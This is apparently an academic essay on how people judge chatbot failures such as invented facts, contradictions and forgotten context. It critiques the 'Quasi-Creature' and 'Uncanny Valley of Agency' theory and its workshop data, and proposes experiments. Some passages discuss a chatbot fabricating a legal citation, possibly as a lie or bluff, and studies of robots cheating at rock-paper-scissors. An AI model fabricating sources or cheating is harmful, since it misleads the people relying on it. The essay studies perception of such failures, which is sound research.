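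People probably process a mismatched face and voice differently from an answer that changes over time. Gong and Nass compare participants' slower judgements of mismatched faces and voices to the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of another colour. In both cases, people have to handle two conflicting signals at once. To spot a contradiction between Monday's answer and Tuesday's, they have to remember the first answer, and to decide what to make of it, they need some idea of why the answer changed. Lower trust in a mismatched face and voice is therefore only indirect evidence of how people will judge a changed answer.

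In a 1996 experiment by Moon and Nass, some participants used a computer whose personality changed during the session. Participants liked a computer that became more like them better than one that had been like them all along. People tend to react the same way to a person who becomes more like them, so CASA doesn't predict that people will dislike every change in a machine's conduct. Users may like a chatbot more if it gradually picks up their style, but they should like it less if an update makes it brisk and so less like them. The 1996 computer changed only its manner, not its facts, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when a machine reverses its advice.

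### Applying human rules to chatbot failures

No experiment described so far used a machine that invented facts, reversed its answers or forgot what the user had said. We can still use Reeves and Nass's substitution method to work out what CASA predicts.

People trust a speaker less after a false statement, and how much they blame the speaker depends on what the speaker knew. CASA predicts that they will judge a chatbot's hallucinations the same way. It also predicts that if doubt takes effort, as Reeves and Nass argued, a busy or tired user will tend to believe a fluent invention, much as most of us believe a colleague who gives us a name and a date.

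Someone who gives different answers to the same question on different days seems unreliable, so the theory predicts that a chatbot that contradicts itself will seem unreliable too. But people usually accept a change that has a good reason. Patients don't usually lose faith in a doctor who changes her advice after a blood test, but they may if she seems unaware that she ever said anything else. Likewise, a chatbot should lose less trust if it acknowledges its earlier answer and explains the change. A chatbot that has lost the earlier answer can't do this, so the user sees both a contradiction and a memory lapse.

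A chatbot that loses context should seem inattentive, like a friend who serves a guest a nut dessert after being warned about the guest's allergy. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, apply to robots a distinction from research on human responsibility, between failing through lack of ability and failing through lack of effort. We blame people more for lack of effort, and few people would be angry with the friend if he had a serious memory illness. CASA should therefore predict more resentment towards a chatbot that the user thinks can remember, whether or not it really can. Clay and colleagues recommend that developers give conversational agents something like human memory, partly to meet users' social expectations.

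People may react less severely than the theory predicts, because they seem to make some allowances for machines. Clay and colleagues cite a study that compared messages sent to other people with messages sent to the chatbot Cleverbot. People sent the chatbot more messages, but shorter ones, with a smaller vocabulary and more profanity. Clay and colleagues suggest that people expect a chatbot to follow social conventions but may relax some of them once they know they are talking to one.

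### An invented legal citation

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant for a precedent about late delivery. The assistant gives her a case with the names of both parties, a court, a year and a page number. She cites it in a brief, and the judge's clerk can't find the case because it doesn't exist. If the assistant is a junior colleague, the lawyer could explain this in at least three ways.

She may decide that he lied, knowing the case did not exist and wanting her to believe it did. She will then blame him heavily and probably be angry. She will also doubt the rest of his work, even work unrelated to case law, since she sees the problem as his honesty rather than his knowledge.

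Or she may think he was bluffing, and wrote the case down as though he knew it existed when he had no idea. She will still blame him a good deal, but for recklessness rather than deceit. From then on she will distrust his confidence more than his motives. She might start asking him where he found things, but still trust him on subjects he clearly knows.

The third possibility is that he made an honest mistake, perhaps by copying the reference from a faulty database. She will blame him only slightly, if at all, and an apology will probably be enough. She may check his citations for a week or two, but she has no reason to think less of his character.

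Now suppose the assistant is a chatbot. CASA predicts that the lawyer will react as she would to a colleague, but all three reactions fit that prediction. She is following a social script whether she calls the chatbot a liar or tells it not to worry. The theory doesn't predict which script she will use, and the script determines how much she blames the chatbot and what she trusts it with next.

Bluffing may best describe what the model did, because developers often reward models for guessing. But CASA is about the script people apply, which may not fit. Gambino and colleagues point out that people can stretch a familiar script, such as the one for ordering a beer at a local bar, to cover a new situation. Most lawyers have dealt with liars, bluffers and honest mistakes, but few have had a human colleague invent a case for no apparent reason, so they would have to stretch a familiar script.

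The evidence that people normally use to choose between these scripts is ambiguous here. A person who gives a complete reference, down to the page, usually either has the source in front of them or is making it up, so a false one suggests a lie or a bluff. But people normally lie for a reason, and the chatbot has no career to protect, which makes a mistake seem more likely. If the lawyer asks whether the case is real and the chatbot insists that it is, lying will seem more plausible, but she may decide it was a mistake if the chatbot corrects itself at once.

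She is also partly responsible for the failure, because she filed the brief without checking the citation. The more deceitful the assistant was, the less she has to answer for, so if the self-serving bias applies, she should lean towards the harsher scripts, and more so than a colleague who only hears the story. Moon and Nass's results suggest that she should be more lenient if the chatbot's personality resembles hers. These predictions are more specific than the claim that people treat chatbots socially, but they come from combining CASA with research on blame, and later tests of the self-serving bias give us little reason to be confident in them.

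### Could any reaction count against the theory?

The problem of choosing a script makes CASA incomplete in a further way than Nass and Moon conceded. Even if we knew for certain that a user was responding socially, we would not know how much blame to expect. The theory can still be right that people respond socially without predicting which social response they will give.

It also makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher who sees the result first can usually find a human rule to match. This had already happened in the research on personality. The 1995 experiment started from the rule that people prefer others similar to themselves. In their stick-figure study, Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer a character whose personality complemented their own. Either preference is a plausible rule about people, so CASA could accommodate both results.

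Reactions that don't look social are also a problem for the theory. Gambino and colleagues offer two explanations for experiments in which CASA's predictions failed. Participants may have responded mindfully, recognizing that they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treating it as one. Or people may now have separate scripts for machines, which they follow just as mindlessly as social ones. Both explanations are plausible, but unless researchers measure mindlessness or identify the scripts in advance, they can use them to explain away almost any failed prediction.

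Errors make this worse because, under CASA, an error could either provoke the anger that a person would get for the same mistake or end the social response altogether. Reeves and Nass wrote that old habits prevail "absent a significant warning that we've been fooled", and discovering that a case doesn't exist is a fairly significant warning. It might remind the lawyer that she is using software, and she might then stop reacting to the chatbot as a colleague and calmly look for a better research tool.

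A fair test would have to establish which social script applies before measuring blame. Researchers could tell everyone about the same invented citation but vary the explanation. One group would learn that the assistant had searched, found nothing and made up a case anyway. Another would learn that it had never searched, and a third that it had copied the case from a faulty database. Researchers would tell half of each group that the assistant was a person and the other half that it was a chatbot.

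CASA predicts that people will blame both a person and a chatbot most for a lie, less for a bluff and least for an honest mistake, even if they blame the chatbot less in every case. The prediction fails if the explanation greatly changes how much they blame the person but hardly changes how much they blame the chatbot. Before asking about blame, the researchers should also ask participants what they think the assistant knew. Some people may not believe that a chatbot can know a case is false, whatever explanation they are given, and they would then be judging a different failure from the one the researchers intended.

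## Is the case against the theory sound?

CASA is vague enough to accommodate almost any reaction to a chatbot's mistake. Some critics make the more serious complaint that generative AI falls outside the theory altogether. Manhaes, Miller and Schroeder make this case most fully in *The Quasi-Creature and the Uncanny Valley of Agency* (2025). They accept that CASA explains how people respond to machines with steady social cues. But they argue that a chatbot that invents facts or loses track of the conversation produces a new kind of frustration, because users can't treat it as either a tool or a social actor.

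### Neither tool nor partner

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. CASA explains people's reactions to consistent social cues.
2. Generative AI seems to act on its own, but not consistently. It can write an elegant poem and then state that a horse has six legs.
3. Users therefore see its failures as failures of understanding or intention, and not as mechanical faults.
4. So they experience it as neither a predictable tool nor a coherent social partner, but as a new kind of thing, a "Quasi-Creature".

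The name refers mainly to how an AI seems to its user at a particular moment. For example, a designer asks a chatbot to shorten a list and gets a longer one. She rewords the request and gets a list about something else. She simplifies it, and the chatbot asks her a question she answered ten minutes ago. According to Manhaes and colleagues, she has gone from trying to fix a tool to trying to manage a creature that won't cooperate.

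The case against the theory starts from a weak premise, because neither of CASA's conditions requires consistent cues, and Nass and his colleagues ran several experiments on cues that clashed. Manhaes and colleagues say the theory doesn't fully account for hallucination or lost context, but the 2020 article they cite for this, by Gambino and colleagues, discusses neither. And if people do develop separate scripts for machines, as Gambino and colleagues propose, someone who has spent months using a chatbot that loses context may simply have learned to repeat the important details, much as we learn to speak up for a relative who is hard of hearing. She can do that without seeing the chatbot as a new kind of being.

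Most of the argument depends on the claim that users read failures as breaches of understanding or intention. Manhaes and colleagues cite Reeves and Nass's 1996 book for this claim, but the book came out long before generative AI chatbots. The claim may well be true, but it needs evidence from people using generative AI.

Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. An old car that starts only some mornings is unpredictable, but it's still a tool. A friend who borrows money and changes his story each week about when he'll repay it isn't a coherent partner, but he is still a social actor, and people have plenty of rules for dealing with him. The argument only works if "tool" means a predictable tool and "social actor" means a coherent one, a definition of social actor that has never been part of CASA.

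People may also see an AI as both a tool and a partner. In *Generative AI in Training and Coaching* (2025), trainers and coaches described generative AI as a technical tool and as a partner that helped them structure their thoughts. Someone could use a chatbot as a search engine and later argue with it, and explaining this would not require a third category.

Manhaes and colleagues call the problem "ontological", meaning it concerns what kind of thing the AI is. They draw on philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that common sense depends on having a body and growing up in a culture. But CASA is a theory of how people react, and it already assumes that the machine isn't a person. The computer tutor of 1994 had no body or upbringing either, so lacking them can't explain why people would react differently to a chatbot. Lacking a body also doesn't explain why a chatbot loses the previous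 message, since longer context windows and stored memory have already made that less common.

### Heidegger's hammer

Manhaes and colleagues describe the moment of failure using two terms from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Someone driving in nails normally attends to the shelf she is building and hardly notices the hammer. Heidegger called a tool used this way "ready-to-hand". If she stops to examine the hammer as an object with a certain weight and shape, it is "present-at-hand". Manhaes and colleagues write that generative AI keeps switching between the two, because users hardly notice it when it answers well but study it as a problem when it doesn't.

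They leave out the stage in between, which matters most here. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger (1962) wrote that we discover a tool is damaged while using it, and that it then becomes conspicuous but remains equipment. The English translation calls such a tool "un-ready-to-hand". *Being and Time* also covers things that merely get in our way, and a translators' note offers "recalcitrant" as one word for them. Manhaes and colleagues use the same word for the moment when the user stops dealing with a broken hammer and starts dealing with an entity, but on Heidegger's account an ordinary object such as a stuck drawer can also be recalcitrant.

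Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, produced this kind of breakdown with a computer mouse. Participants used it to keep a moving dot near the centre of a screen while counting backwards aloud in threes. Halfway through the minute-long task, the experimenters made the pointer jump around for six seconds. The nine people in the analysis counted more slowly during the disruption and returned to roughly their earlier speed afterwards. Dotov and colleagues inferred that participants had begun to notice the mouse itself, though they measured this only through the counting. Presumably nobody thought the mouse had intentions, and a chatbot that breaks someone's concentration may be having no more effect than the mouse did.

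### Dennett's chess computer

Manhaes and colleagues also use an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An opponent using the design stance works through its program, while one using the physical stance traces the physical state of its circuits. An opponent using the intentional stance assumes that the computer has the goal of winning and knows where the pieces are, then works out the most rational move. With the best chess programs, the intentional stance was already the only practical choice.

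According to Manhaes and colleagues, chatbot users take the intentional stance automatically, and a bad enough failure ends it by revealing that the machine understands nothing. The user then suffers what they call "cognitive whiplash". They compare the AI to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following rules for arranging Chinese characters.

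Dennett thought the stance works differently. A person can take it without believing that the computer really has beliefs, so learning that it has none doesn't refute the stance. A run of failed predictions does count against it, and Dennett described how people deal with those. We first suppose that the other party lacked some information. If that doesn't help, we lower our opinion of their rationality. We give up the stance only in extreme cases, and then look for patterns in how they respond, as a mechanic would with a machine.

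The man whose chatbot suggests an almond dessert for a guest who can't eat nuts can explain the mistake in any of these ways. He can decide that the chatbot missed his message, isn't very careful, or only takes in the last part of a long conversation. Dennett thought that people could switch between stances at will without contradicting themselves, so the man can think all three in one evening.

Dennett's account does suggest a better argument for the "neither" view. Suppose a chatbot is too complicated for its user to predict from its design, and too erratic for her to predict by treating it as rational. Then no stance gives her a good way to anticipate what it will do. Strasser (2023) proposes a separate "AI-stance" to fill this kind of gap, because the usual choice between intentional action and mere behaviour fits machines badly. But a chatbot that people choose to keep using is probably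 right often enough for the intentional stance to work most of the time. And a user who can't predict a chatbot may just think it's unreliable rather than see it as a new kind of creature.

The theory is also unclear about the order of events. When discussing Dennett, Manhaes and colleagues describe a user who treats the AI as a mind until a failure destroys that impression. Later, they describe her treating it as a tool until a failure makes her start looking for a mind. The first account predicts that an error makes people see less of a mind in a chatbot, while the second predicts that they see more. Both could happen in turn, but the theory would then need to explain when each does.

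### A valley with a missing variable

The "Uncanny Valley of Agency" is a graph that Manhaes and colleagues adapted from robotics. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), an essay first published in Japanese in 1970, plots how much affinity people feel for an object against how human it looks. An industrial robot scores low on both, and a toy robot with a face and limbs scores higher on both. Affinity then drops into a valley for a realistic prosthetic hand, which looks real until a handshake reveals that it's cold and limp. It rises again for a healthy person.

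Manhaes and colleagues replace human likeness with perceived agency, on a scale that runs from a calculator to a human partner. They replace affinity with trust and "cognitive comfort". They expect comfort to rise at first as a machine seems more agentic, then plunge when a highly agentic machine proves erratic, and finally rise again.

A chatbot is in this graph's valley because it's unreliable, but neither axis measures reliability. Mori's graph doesn't have this problem because its horizontal axis measures how human something looks, which is why the prosthetic hand is in his valley. Two chatbots can seem equally agentic even if one remembers the nut allergy and the other forgets it. They would be at the same point on the new graph's horizontal axis, but people would trust them differently.

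We can repair the theory by adding the missing variable. Let *C* be comfort, *A* perceived agency and *U* unreliability, and suppose that

*C* = *a* + *bA* − *cU* − *dAU*.

Each extra unit of unreliability then lowers comfort by *c* + *dA* units. If *d* is zero, an error lowers people's comfort with a calculator and a chatbot equally. If *d* is positive, it lowers their comfort with the chatbot more, which seems to be Manhaes and colleagues' main point.

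But in this equation, comfort changes with agency in a straight line at any fixed level of unreliability, so there is no valley. A valley appears only if the systems partway along the agency scale happen to be the least reliable. It would then reflect the machines currently on sale, and would disappear if chatbots became dependable.

Perceived agency may also change when a chatbot fails. Grundke et al. (2024) list memory among the mental abilities that make up agency, along with others such as planning and self-control. If users think of agency this way, a chatbot that forgets should seem less agentic and more like a calculator.

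The idea of an uncanny valley that depends on a machine's apparent mind rather than its looks predates this paper. Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, used virtual reality and found an aversion to computers that seemed emotionally aware. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) had people read descriptions of robots in online experiments. A robot that could plan and control itself seemed eerier than one presented as a tool, and a robot that could feel seemed eerier still. So apparent agency can make people uneasy even without an error. However, eeriness is different from frustration, and most people who swear at a chatbot for losing their instructions probably don't find it creepy.

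In 2023, Clay and colleagues had already linked basic mistakes by humanlike agents to the uncanny valley, but they found mixed evidence on chatbots. In one study they reviewed, a plain text chatbot caused less unease than an avatar reading the same text aloud.

### The "Move 78" workshop

Manhaes and colleagues base their theory on "Move 78", a three-hour workshop they ran in May 2025 at a North American university of art and design. Thirty-seven students and teachers took part, mostly from design and business management, and most already used generative AI often. Five worked alone, 12 in pairs and 20 in small groups.

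Participants used a text chatbot for about an hour to think up new services and fill in five worksheets. The researchers controlled the material the chatbot drew on, so they could deliberately make it behave in unexplained and unpredictable ways. Participants could react to a reply with a heart, thumbs up or thumbs down, or flag it for human review. Afterwards they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was.

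On a scale from 1 to 20, frustration averaged 15.08 and mental demand 15.27. One person complained that the chatbot was "not remembering the previous conversation" and needed the context again with every question. Others found its answers vague or said it ignored instructions. It also kept sending the same message congratulating people on asking a question that it might need to investigate further.

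These complaints are good evidence that context loss annoys people, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Invented facts and contradictions are not among the most common complaints, and a canned message that keeps coming back is very consistent behavior. The complaints clearly show the chatbot's failures, but nothing in them suggests the flashes of superhuman ability that are supposed to make a Quasi-Creature so disturbing.

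Manhaes and colleagues then looked at which other measures rose or fell with frustration. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the data points for two measures lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that the measures have no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with frustration |
|---|---|
| Participant's rating of their own performance | −0.88 |
| Perceived efficiency of the AI | −0.85 |
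| Share of reactions that were negative | +0.82 |
| Number of questions asked | +0.74 |
| Familiarity with AI before the workshop | +0.61 |

They take the number of questions as a sign that people were struggling and kept asking because the answers were no use. That seems right, or at least more likely than the idea that curiosity made people miserable.

Manhaes and colleagues suggest that experienced users have a detailed but brittle picture of how an AI's "mind" works, so a failure damages that picture more than it would a beginner's. A simpler explanation is that experienced users had seen better chatbots. Greater familiarity was associated with lower ratings of this one's efficiency (a correlation of −0.58). When the researchers predicted frustration from familiarity, perceived efficiency and negative reactions together, familiarity added little, with a standardised coefficient of 0.15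 compared with −0.45 for efficiency. So most of the extra frustration among experienced users was associated with their low ratings of the chatbot's efficiency.

### A bad printer would do the same

Everyone in the workshop used the same inconsistent chatbot. Without a comparison group using a consistent one, we can't tell how much of the frustration came from inconsistency and how much from weak answers, the worksheets or the time limit. Participants rated time pressure at nearly 14 out of 20. A consistent chatbot might have lowered the frustration score to 6 or only to 13, and those two results would have very different implications for the theory.

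Manhaes and colleagues measured neither trust nor perceived agency. They treat frustration as the opposite of comfort, which is reasonable enough. But they also use perceived efficiency as a stand-in for agency, which doesn't work because a calculator, their own example of something with almost no agency, is highly efficient.

Even if we accept efficiency as a stand-in for agency, the result counts against Manhaes and colleagues. Frustration was lower where efficiency was higher, so comfort rises with "agency". They describe the correlation of −0.85 as the downward slope of the valley, but on their own axes the line goes up. At best it could be one of the two upward slopes, and we can't tell from the correlation which one it is or whether there is a dip between them.

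An ordinary correlation is the wrong way to look for a valley, because it measures how well a straight line fits. If five machines had agency scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and comfort scores of 5, 3, 1, 3 and 5, the scores would form a perfect valley, but the correlation would be zero. Mori opened his essay by contrasting relationships that only rise with ones that have hills and valleys. Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix, in *Does the uncanny valley exist*, also treat Mori's valley as a claim about a non-linear relationship, and they describe the evidence for it as inconclusive.

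Another problem is that the analysis counts 37 people as 37 separate cases, though 32 of them worked with others. Manhaes and colleagues suggest that partners complained to each other about the chatbot. They use this to explain why people in pairs gave slightly more thumbs down than thumbs up but flagged only 2 replies in 221 questions, while people working alone flagged 8 in 97. If partners did complain to each other, their scores aren't independent.

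We can estimate how much this matters. The study's label for the small groups, "Group 4", suggests that they had four members, which would make 16 teams, counting each person who worked alone as a team. With 37 independent cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between familiarity and frustration runs from about 0.36 to 0.78. In the worst case, where teammates' answers were so alike that each team counts only once, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.85. The correlation between efficiency and frustration stays strong either way, at −0.61 or stronger. So people who thought the chatbot inefficient did tend to be more frustrated, but any theory would predict that.

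Suppose the researchers had given everyone a printer that jammed at random. The people with the most jams would call it inefficient and feel the most frustrated. They would also press the button more often, think they had done badly, and react more negatively. People used to a good printer would be especially annoyed. Every correlation in the table would keep the same sign, and nobody would need to suppose that the printer was a creature, or even that it seemed to have a mind.

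### Illustration and evidence

Manhaes and colleagues anticipate some of this. They say the sample is small, the groups are unequal, and five people working alone are too few for statistical comparisons. They admit they haven't described the chatbot in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and that their own set-up partly shaped the chatbot's failures. They also used a language model to extract and combine some of the data, and concede that nobody could fully audit this. They describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, and say the workshop illustrates the theory but doesn't validate it.

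This defence is partly fair. Researchers often build a theory from a vivid case and test it later, and it would be unreasonable to demand finished proof from a first proposal. But Manhaes and colleagues don't keep to this defence when they discuss their graph, where they write that the data "does not merely support the theory; it plots its coordinates". They can't use the study as a set of measurements to draw a curve and also excuse its flaws by calling it only an illustration.

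The workshop clearly shows people struggling with a chatbot that forgets, but to illustrate an encounter with a Quasi-Creature, it also needs some sign that they took its lapses as failures of a mind. The closest evidence is a user's question about why the chatbot didn't "understand" an instruction. Manhaes and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to work out what the AI was thinking, but people ask the same thing about a car's voice controls. Their paper also puts "understand" in quotation marks, and if the user put them there, she may not have meant the word literally.

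The part of the case that holds up is narrower than a new theory but still useful. The complaints from the workshop suggest that people mind a great deal when a machine forgets something halfway through a job. The link with familiarity is also interesting, because if practice taught people to make allowances for chatbots, we might expect experienced users to be calmer, and these were not. The most useful idea is the one in the equation, that people may judge a machine more harshly for an error when it seems to act on its own. This idea doesn't depend on the valley or the Quasi-Creature, and researchers can test it without giving up CASA.

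### A form, a chatbot and a person

Manhaes and colleagues propose that future studies vary the ratio of coherent to incoherent replies to find the point at which users fall into the valley. This would supply the missing comparison. But it would change both how well the chatbot works and how agentic it seems, so it couldn't rule out a bad-printer explanation. A better study would keep the errors the same and change what appears to be making them.

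For example, researchers could ask people to plan a dinner for eight guests with different needs. Each person would work alone with one of three partners: a search form that lists suggestions and never writes "I", a chatbot, or a helper whom the researchers describe as a person typing in another room. The researchers would write the suggestions beforehand so that all three partners offered the same dishes.

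They would also vary the failures. A third of the people with each partner would get no errors. For another third, the partner would forget four of the guests' needs in a pattern that people could learn, such as forgetting anything mentioned more than five messages earlier. For the rest, it would forget four at random. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of inconsistency from the effect of making mistakes.

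Before and after the task, participants would rate how agentic their partner seemed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) has a short measure that researchers could adapt. People rate how far generative AI systems can make plans and work towards goals, and how far they can exercise self-control, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants would also rate their trust and frustration, and the software would record how often they checked a suggestion against their own notes. After the last error and a first set of ratings, half would see a technical notice about what the partner can't retain, and half would get an apology with a reason. They would then rate their trust again.

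The three readings predict different results:

| How people see the chatbot | Loss of trust after random errors | What restores trust |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool | About the same as for the form | The technical notice |
| As a social actor | Follows the pattern for the person, though perhaps more weakly | The apology and the reason |
| As neither | Greater than for the form or the person | Neither works well |

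If the form and the person lost the same amount of trust, the researchers couldn't use the middle column to tell whether people treat the chatbot as a tool or a social actor, and would have to rely on the remedies. If both remedies helped the chatbot, people might be treating it as a tool and a partner at once. The Quasi-Creature makes the riskiest prediction, that the chatbot will do worse than both the form and the person with exactly the same errors. It deserves credit for making a prediction that could easily fail.

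Even a larger loss for the chatbot wouldn't be conclusive, because people may expect more of a chatbot than of a form or a person. They may expect it to remember everything, as a computer would, and to grasp what matters, as a conversation partner would. The researchers should therefore ask people beforehand how many of the guests' needs they expect their partner to remember. If those expectations account for the extra loss, disappointment would be enough to explain it.

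Such a study would have to be much bigger than Move 78. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two drops in trust would take about 125 people in each of the nine groups, or more than 1,100 in total. The hardest part would be convincing participants that the human helper is human. They may not believe that a person could write fluent menus all evening and forget the same allergy twice, and anyone who suspects a chatbot no longer belongs in the comparison group.

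## Does unpredictability make a machine seem more like a mind, or less?

The Quasi-Creature theory implies both that an error makes people see less of a mind in a chatbot and that it makes them see more. Psychologists who study anthropomorphism mostly expect people to see more. They argue that erratic behaviour needs explaining, and that the explanation people know best is that somebody meant it. But people usually recognise a mind by how much sense its behaviour makes, which is also a good reason to expect them to see less.

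### When people see minds in things

People anthropomorphize the same object at some times and not at others. In *Are you looking at me*, a magazine article from his business school, Chicago Booth, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a driver who sometimes starts the car and thinks no more about it, and sometimes strokes the dashboard and begs. *On seeing human* (2007), which he wrote with Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes a theory of when people anthropomorphize.

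The first factor in their three-factor theory is "elicited agent knowledge". People use what they know about humans to reason about unfamiliar things, and they do this more readily when a voice or a face reminds them of a human. The second factor is loneliness. In one study, lonelier participants attributed more human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner. The third is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings.

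Elicited agent knowledge plays much the same role as CASA's social cues. The other two factors describe the person rather than the machine, so the theory, unlike CASA, can predict that a chatbot may seem to have more of a mind when it starts behaving unpredictably, even if its social cues stay the same.

In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz (2013) explains why seeing a mind might help someone who is confused. Attributing intentions can help people connect events that otherwise look unrelated and predict what will happen next, since someone who wants something will probably try for it again. Waytz describes a 1944 demonstration in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of moving shapes. All but one described it as a human drama. Heider later wrote that, seen purely as movement, the film was "a chaos of juxtaposed items".

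The same reasoning applies to machines. In *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, Waytz (2010) points out that a car seems mindless when it responds exactly to the pedals, but may seem to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward as the driver brakes.

### Malfunctioning computers and unpredictable gadgets

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, tested the effectance prediction in a series of studies. In the first, they asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and to what extent they thought those computers had minds. People who reported more malfunctions saw more of a mind in their computers. This is only a correlation. Someone who spends ten hours a day at a computer will see more crashes and may also have grown attached to it. Someone who already thinks of the computer as moody may count more of its delays as malfunctions.

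In the next three studies, which were experiments, participants judged gadgets and robots that worked either predictably or unpredictably. Each time, they attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. The researchers also scanned some participants' brains and found that unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in regions people use to work out what others are thinking. This partly answers the worry that "my laptop hates me" is just a figure of speech. But those regions have other functions, so the scans can't show that anyone really believed a gadget had a mind.

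Another study varied people's motivation to predict a robot while keeping the robot the same. Participants watched videos of the robot, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen group money for predicting what it would do. This group anthropomorphised the robot more, so wanting to predict a machine seems to be enough to make people anthropomorphise it more, even if the machine is no more erratic. By this reasoning, a lawyer with a filing deadline should see more of a mind in a chatbot than someone idly testing it.

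Finally, the researchers tested whether seeing a mind in something satisfies the wish to understand and predict it. Participants watched short films of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They described two of these in human terms and two objectively, then rated how well they could understand and predict each one. They felt more confident about the ones they had described in human terms.

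The study measured only that feeling, and Waytz leaves open whether people who treat a chess computer as a person are any more likely to beat it. A man who decides that his chatbot is in a bad mood may feel for a while that he understands it, but he'll have to reconsider when it forgets the nut allergy while seeming to be in a good mood.

Waytz also describes similar results from other researchers. Barrett and Johnson had people describe marbles that an electromagnet moved around. Those who controlled the magnet rarely mentioned intentions, while those who didn't were much more likely to. In an experiment by Eyssel and colleagues, people who expected to meet an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more than those who expected a predictable one. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* used language models to simulate chatbot users with various characteristics. When the simulated users wished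 to understand and predict, the share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind rose by 7.6 percentage points. But that result may only show how language models portray such people.

None of the machines in the human studies gave its user false information. According to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, even the unpredictable gadgets performed their functions. An unpredictable alarm clock that rolls off in a new direction each morning does something a person might choose to do, but it's harder to think of a reason for giving a horse six legs.

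### A robot that cheats

Short and colleagues came closer to the problem in 2010, when they had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot played some people fairly. Against others, it sometimes announced that it had won a round it had lost, or switched to the winning gesture after seeing the player's hand. People who played a cheating robot rated the game as less fair and honest, and they attributed more of a mind to the robot. However, they tended to see the changed gesture as cheating and the false announcement, which is more like a hallucination, as a malfunction.

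The changed gesture also involved extra movement, which could have made the robot look livelier. In 2015, Litoiu and colleagues tested this possibility with 83 players and a robot that always changed its gesture, but not always to its own advantage. People were more likely to notice the change, and far more likely to protest, when the robot turned a loss into a win.

In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and Scassellati had 80 people each play 30 rounds against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or merely stretched its hand. Players reacted strongly to all three offences, but afterwards only those whose robot had cheated were more likely to describe it as an agent. Swearing is surprising, but a programmer may have added it as a joke, whereas a robot that cheats seems to have a goal.

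A little probability shows why this matters. Suppose that the robot is about to lose and changes its gesture. If the change is a random fault, it will produce the winning gesture half the time and a tie the other half, so three winning changes in a row have a probability of 1/8. A robot that is trying to win will produce the winning gesture every time. Three such changes should therefore make an observer's odds on cheating, as opposed to a fault, eight times higher. In general,

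odds on intention afterwards = odds before × *P*(event if intended) / *P*(event if a fault).

An unexpected event should make a machine seem more intentional only if an intention would be more likely than a fault to produce it. Terada and Ito (2011) argue in *HAI for Deceiving People* that unexpected events make people look for an intention because their current way of understanding a thing has stopped working. But people may not find an intention if a fault explains the event better. If a chatbot forgets a user's allergy, a faulty memory would explain it, and few people can imagine why the chatbot would want to forget. An invented legal case is harder to judge, because a fault or a lie could produce it.

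### When nonsense gives the machine away

Unpredictability could also make a machine seem less like a mind. According to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, which follows Dennett, people who attribute goals to a machine also expect it to be rational, predictable and consistent. A machine that is none of these things should then seem mindless. If a friend cancelled dinner three times, we might suspect him of avoiding us. But if he answered a question about dinner with the boiling point of tin, we would worry about his health, and if a chatbot did the same, we would assume it was broken.

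People are also less likely to see a mind in a machine when they can explain its behaviour another way. *Seeing Minds in Others* describes people attributing intentions to computers when they are uncertain and know too little about computers to explain the behaviour any other way. A user who has read about context windows can explain a forgotten allergy without supposing that the chatbot is careless. This may be why some experienced users stay calm, although those in the Move 78 workshop did not.

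How much a machine seems like a mind can also depend on why it appears to fail. Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed people videos of robots failing at tasks, apparently from either lack of ability or lack of effort. People saw more agency in the robots that seemed not to try.

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, allow for both predictions. They argue that a robot's humanlike features prompt a first impression, which its behaviour then reinforces, revises or suppresses. They also suggest that inconsistent humanlike features may produce no impression of a mind, and that early encounters may prompt richer impressions than later ones, once people know more about how robots work. They offer a framework rather than findings, but it would explain why a chatbot's first strange reply has a different effect from its fiftieth.

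### Thinking and feeling

Both predictions treat mind as a single quantity that people see more or less of. But when researchers ask people how capable different beings are of planning, remembering, feeling pain and so on, the answers fall into groups. One common scheme has two groups, agency (planning and acting) and experience (sensing and feeling). Another divides mental capacities into body, heart and mind.

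Agency in this sense is different from perceived agency, the impression that a machine is acting on its own. A shopping trolley with a bad wheel seems to steer itself, but nobody thinks it has a plan. An erratic chatbot could likewise seem more wilful but less competent, and a questionnaire that combined the two would show no change.

*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* suggests treating agency and experience separately. Participants played a repeated game for money against a human, a robot or a computer, then judged who had caused a disappointing reward and who was responsible for it. Participants who saw more agency in the robot after the game considered it less of a cause, and those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible. Neither relationship appeared with the computer. These are correlations, so we can't tell whether people's view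 of the robot shaped their judgments or the other way round.

### Companions, tools and machines

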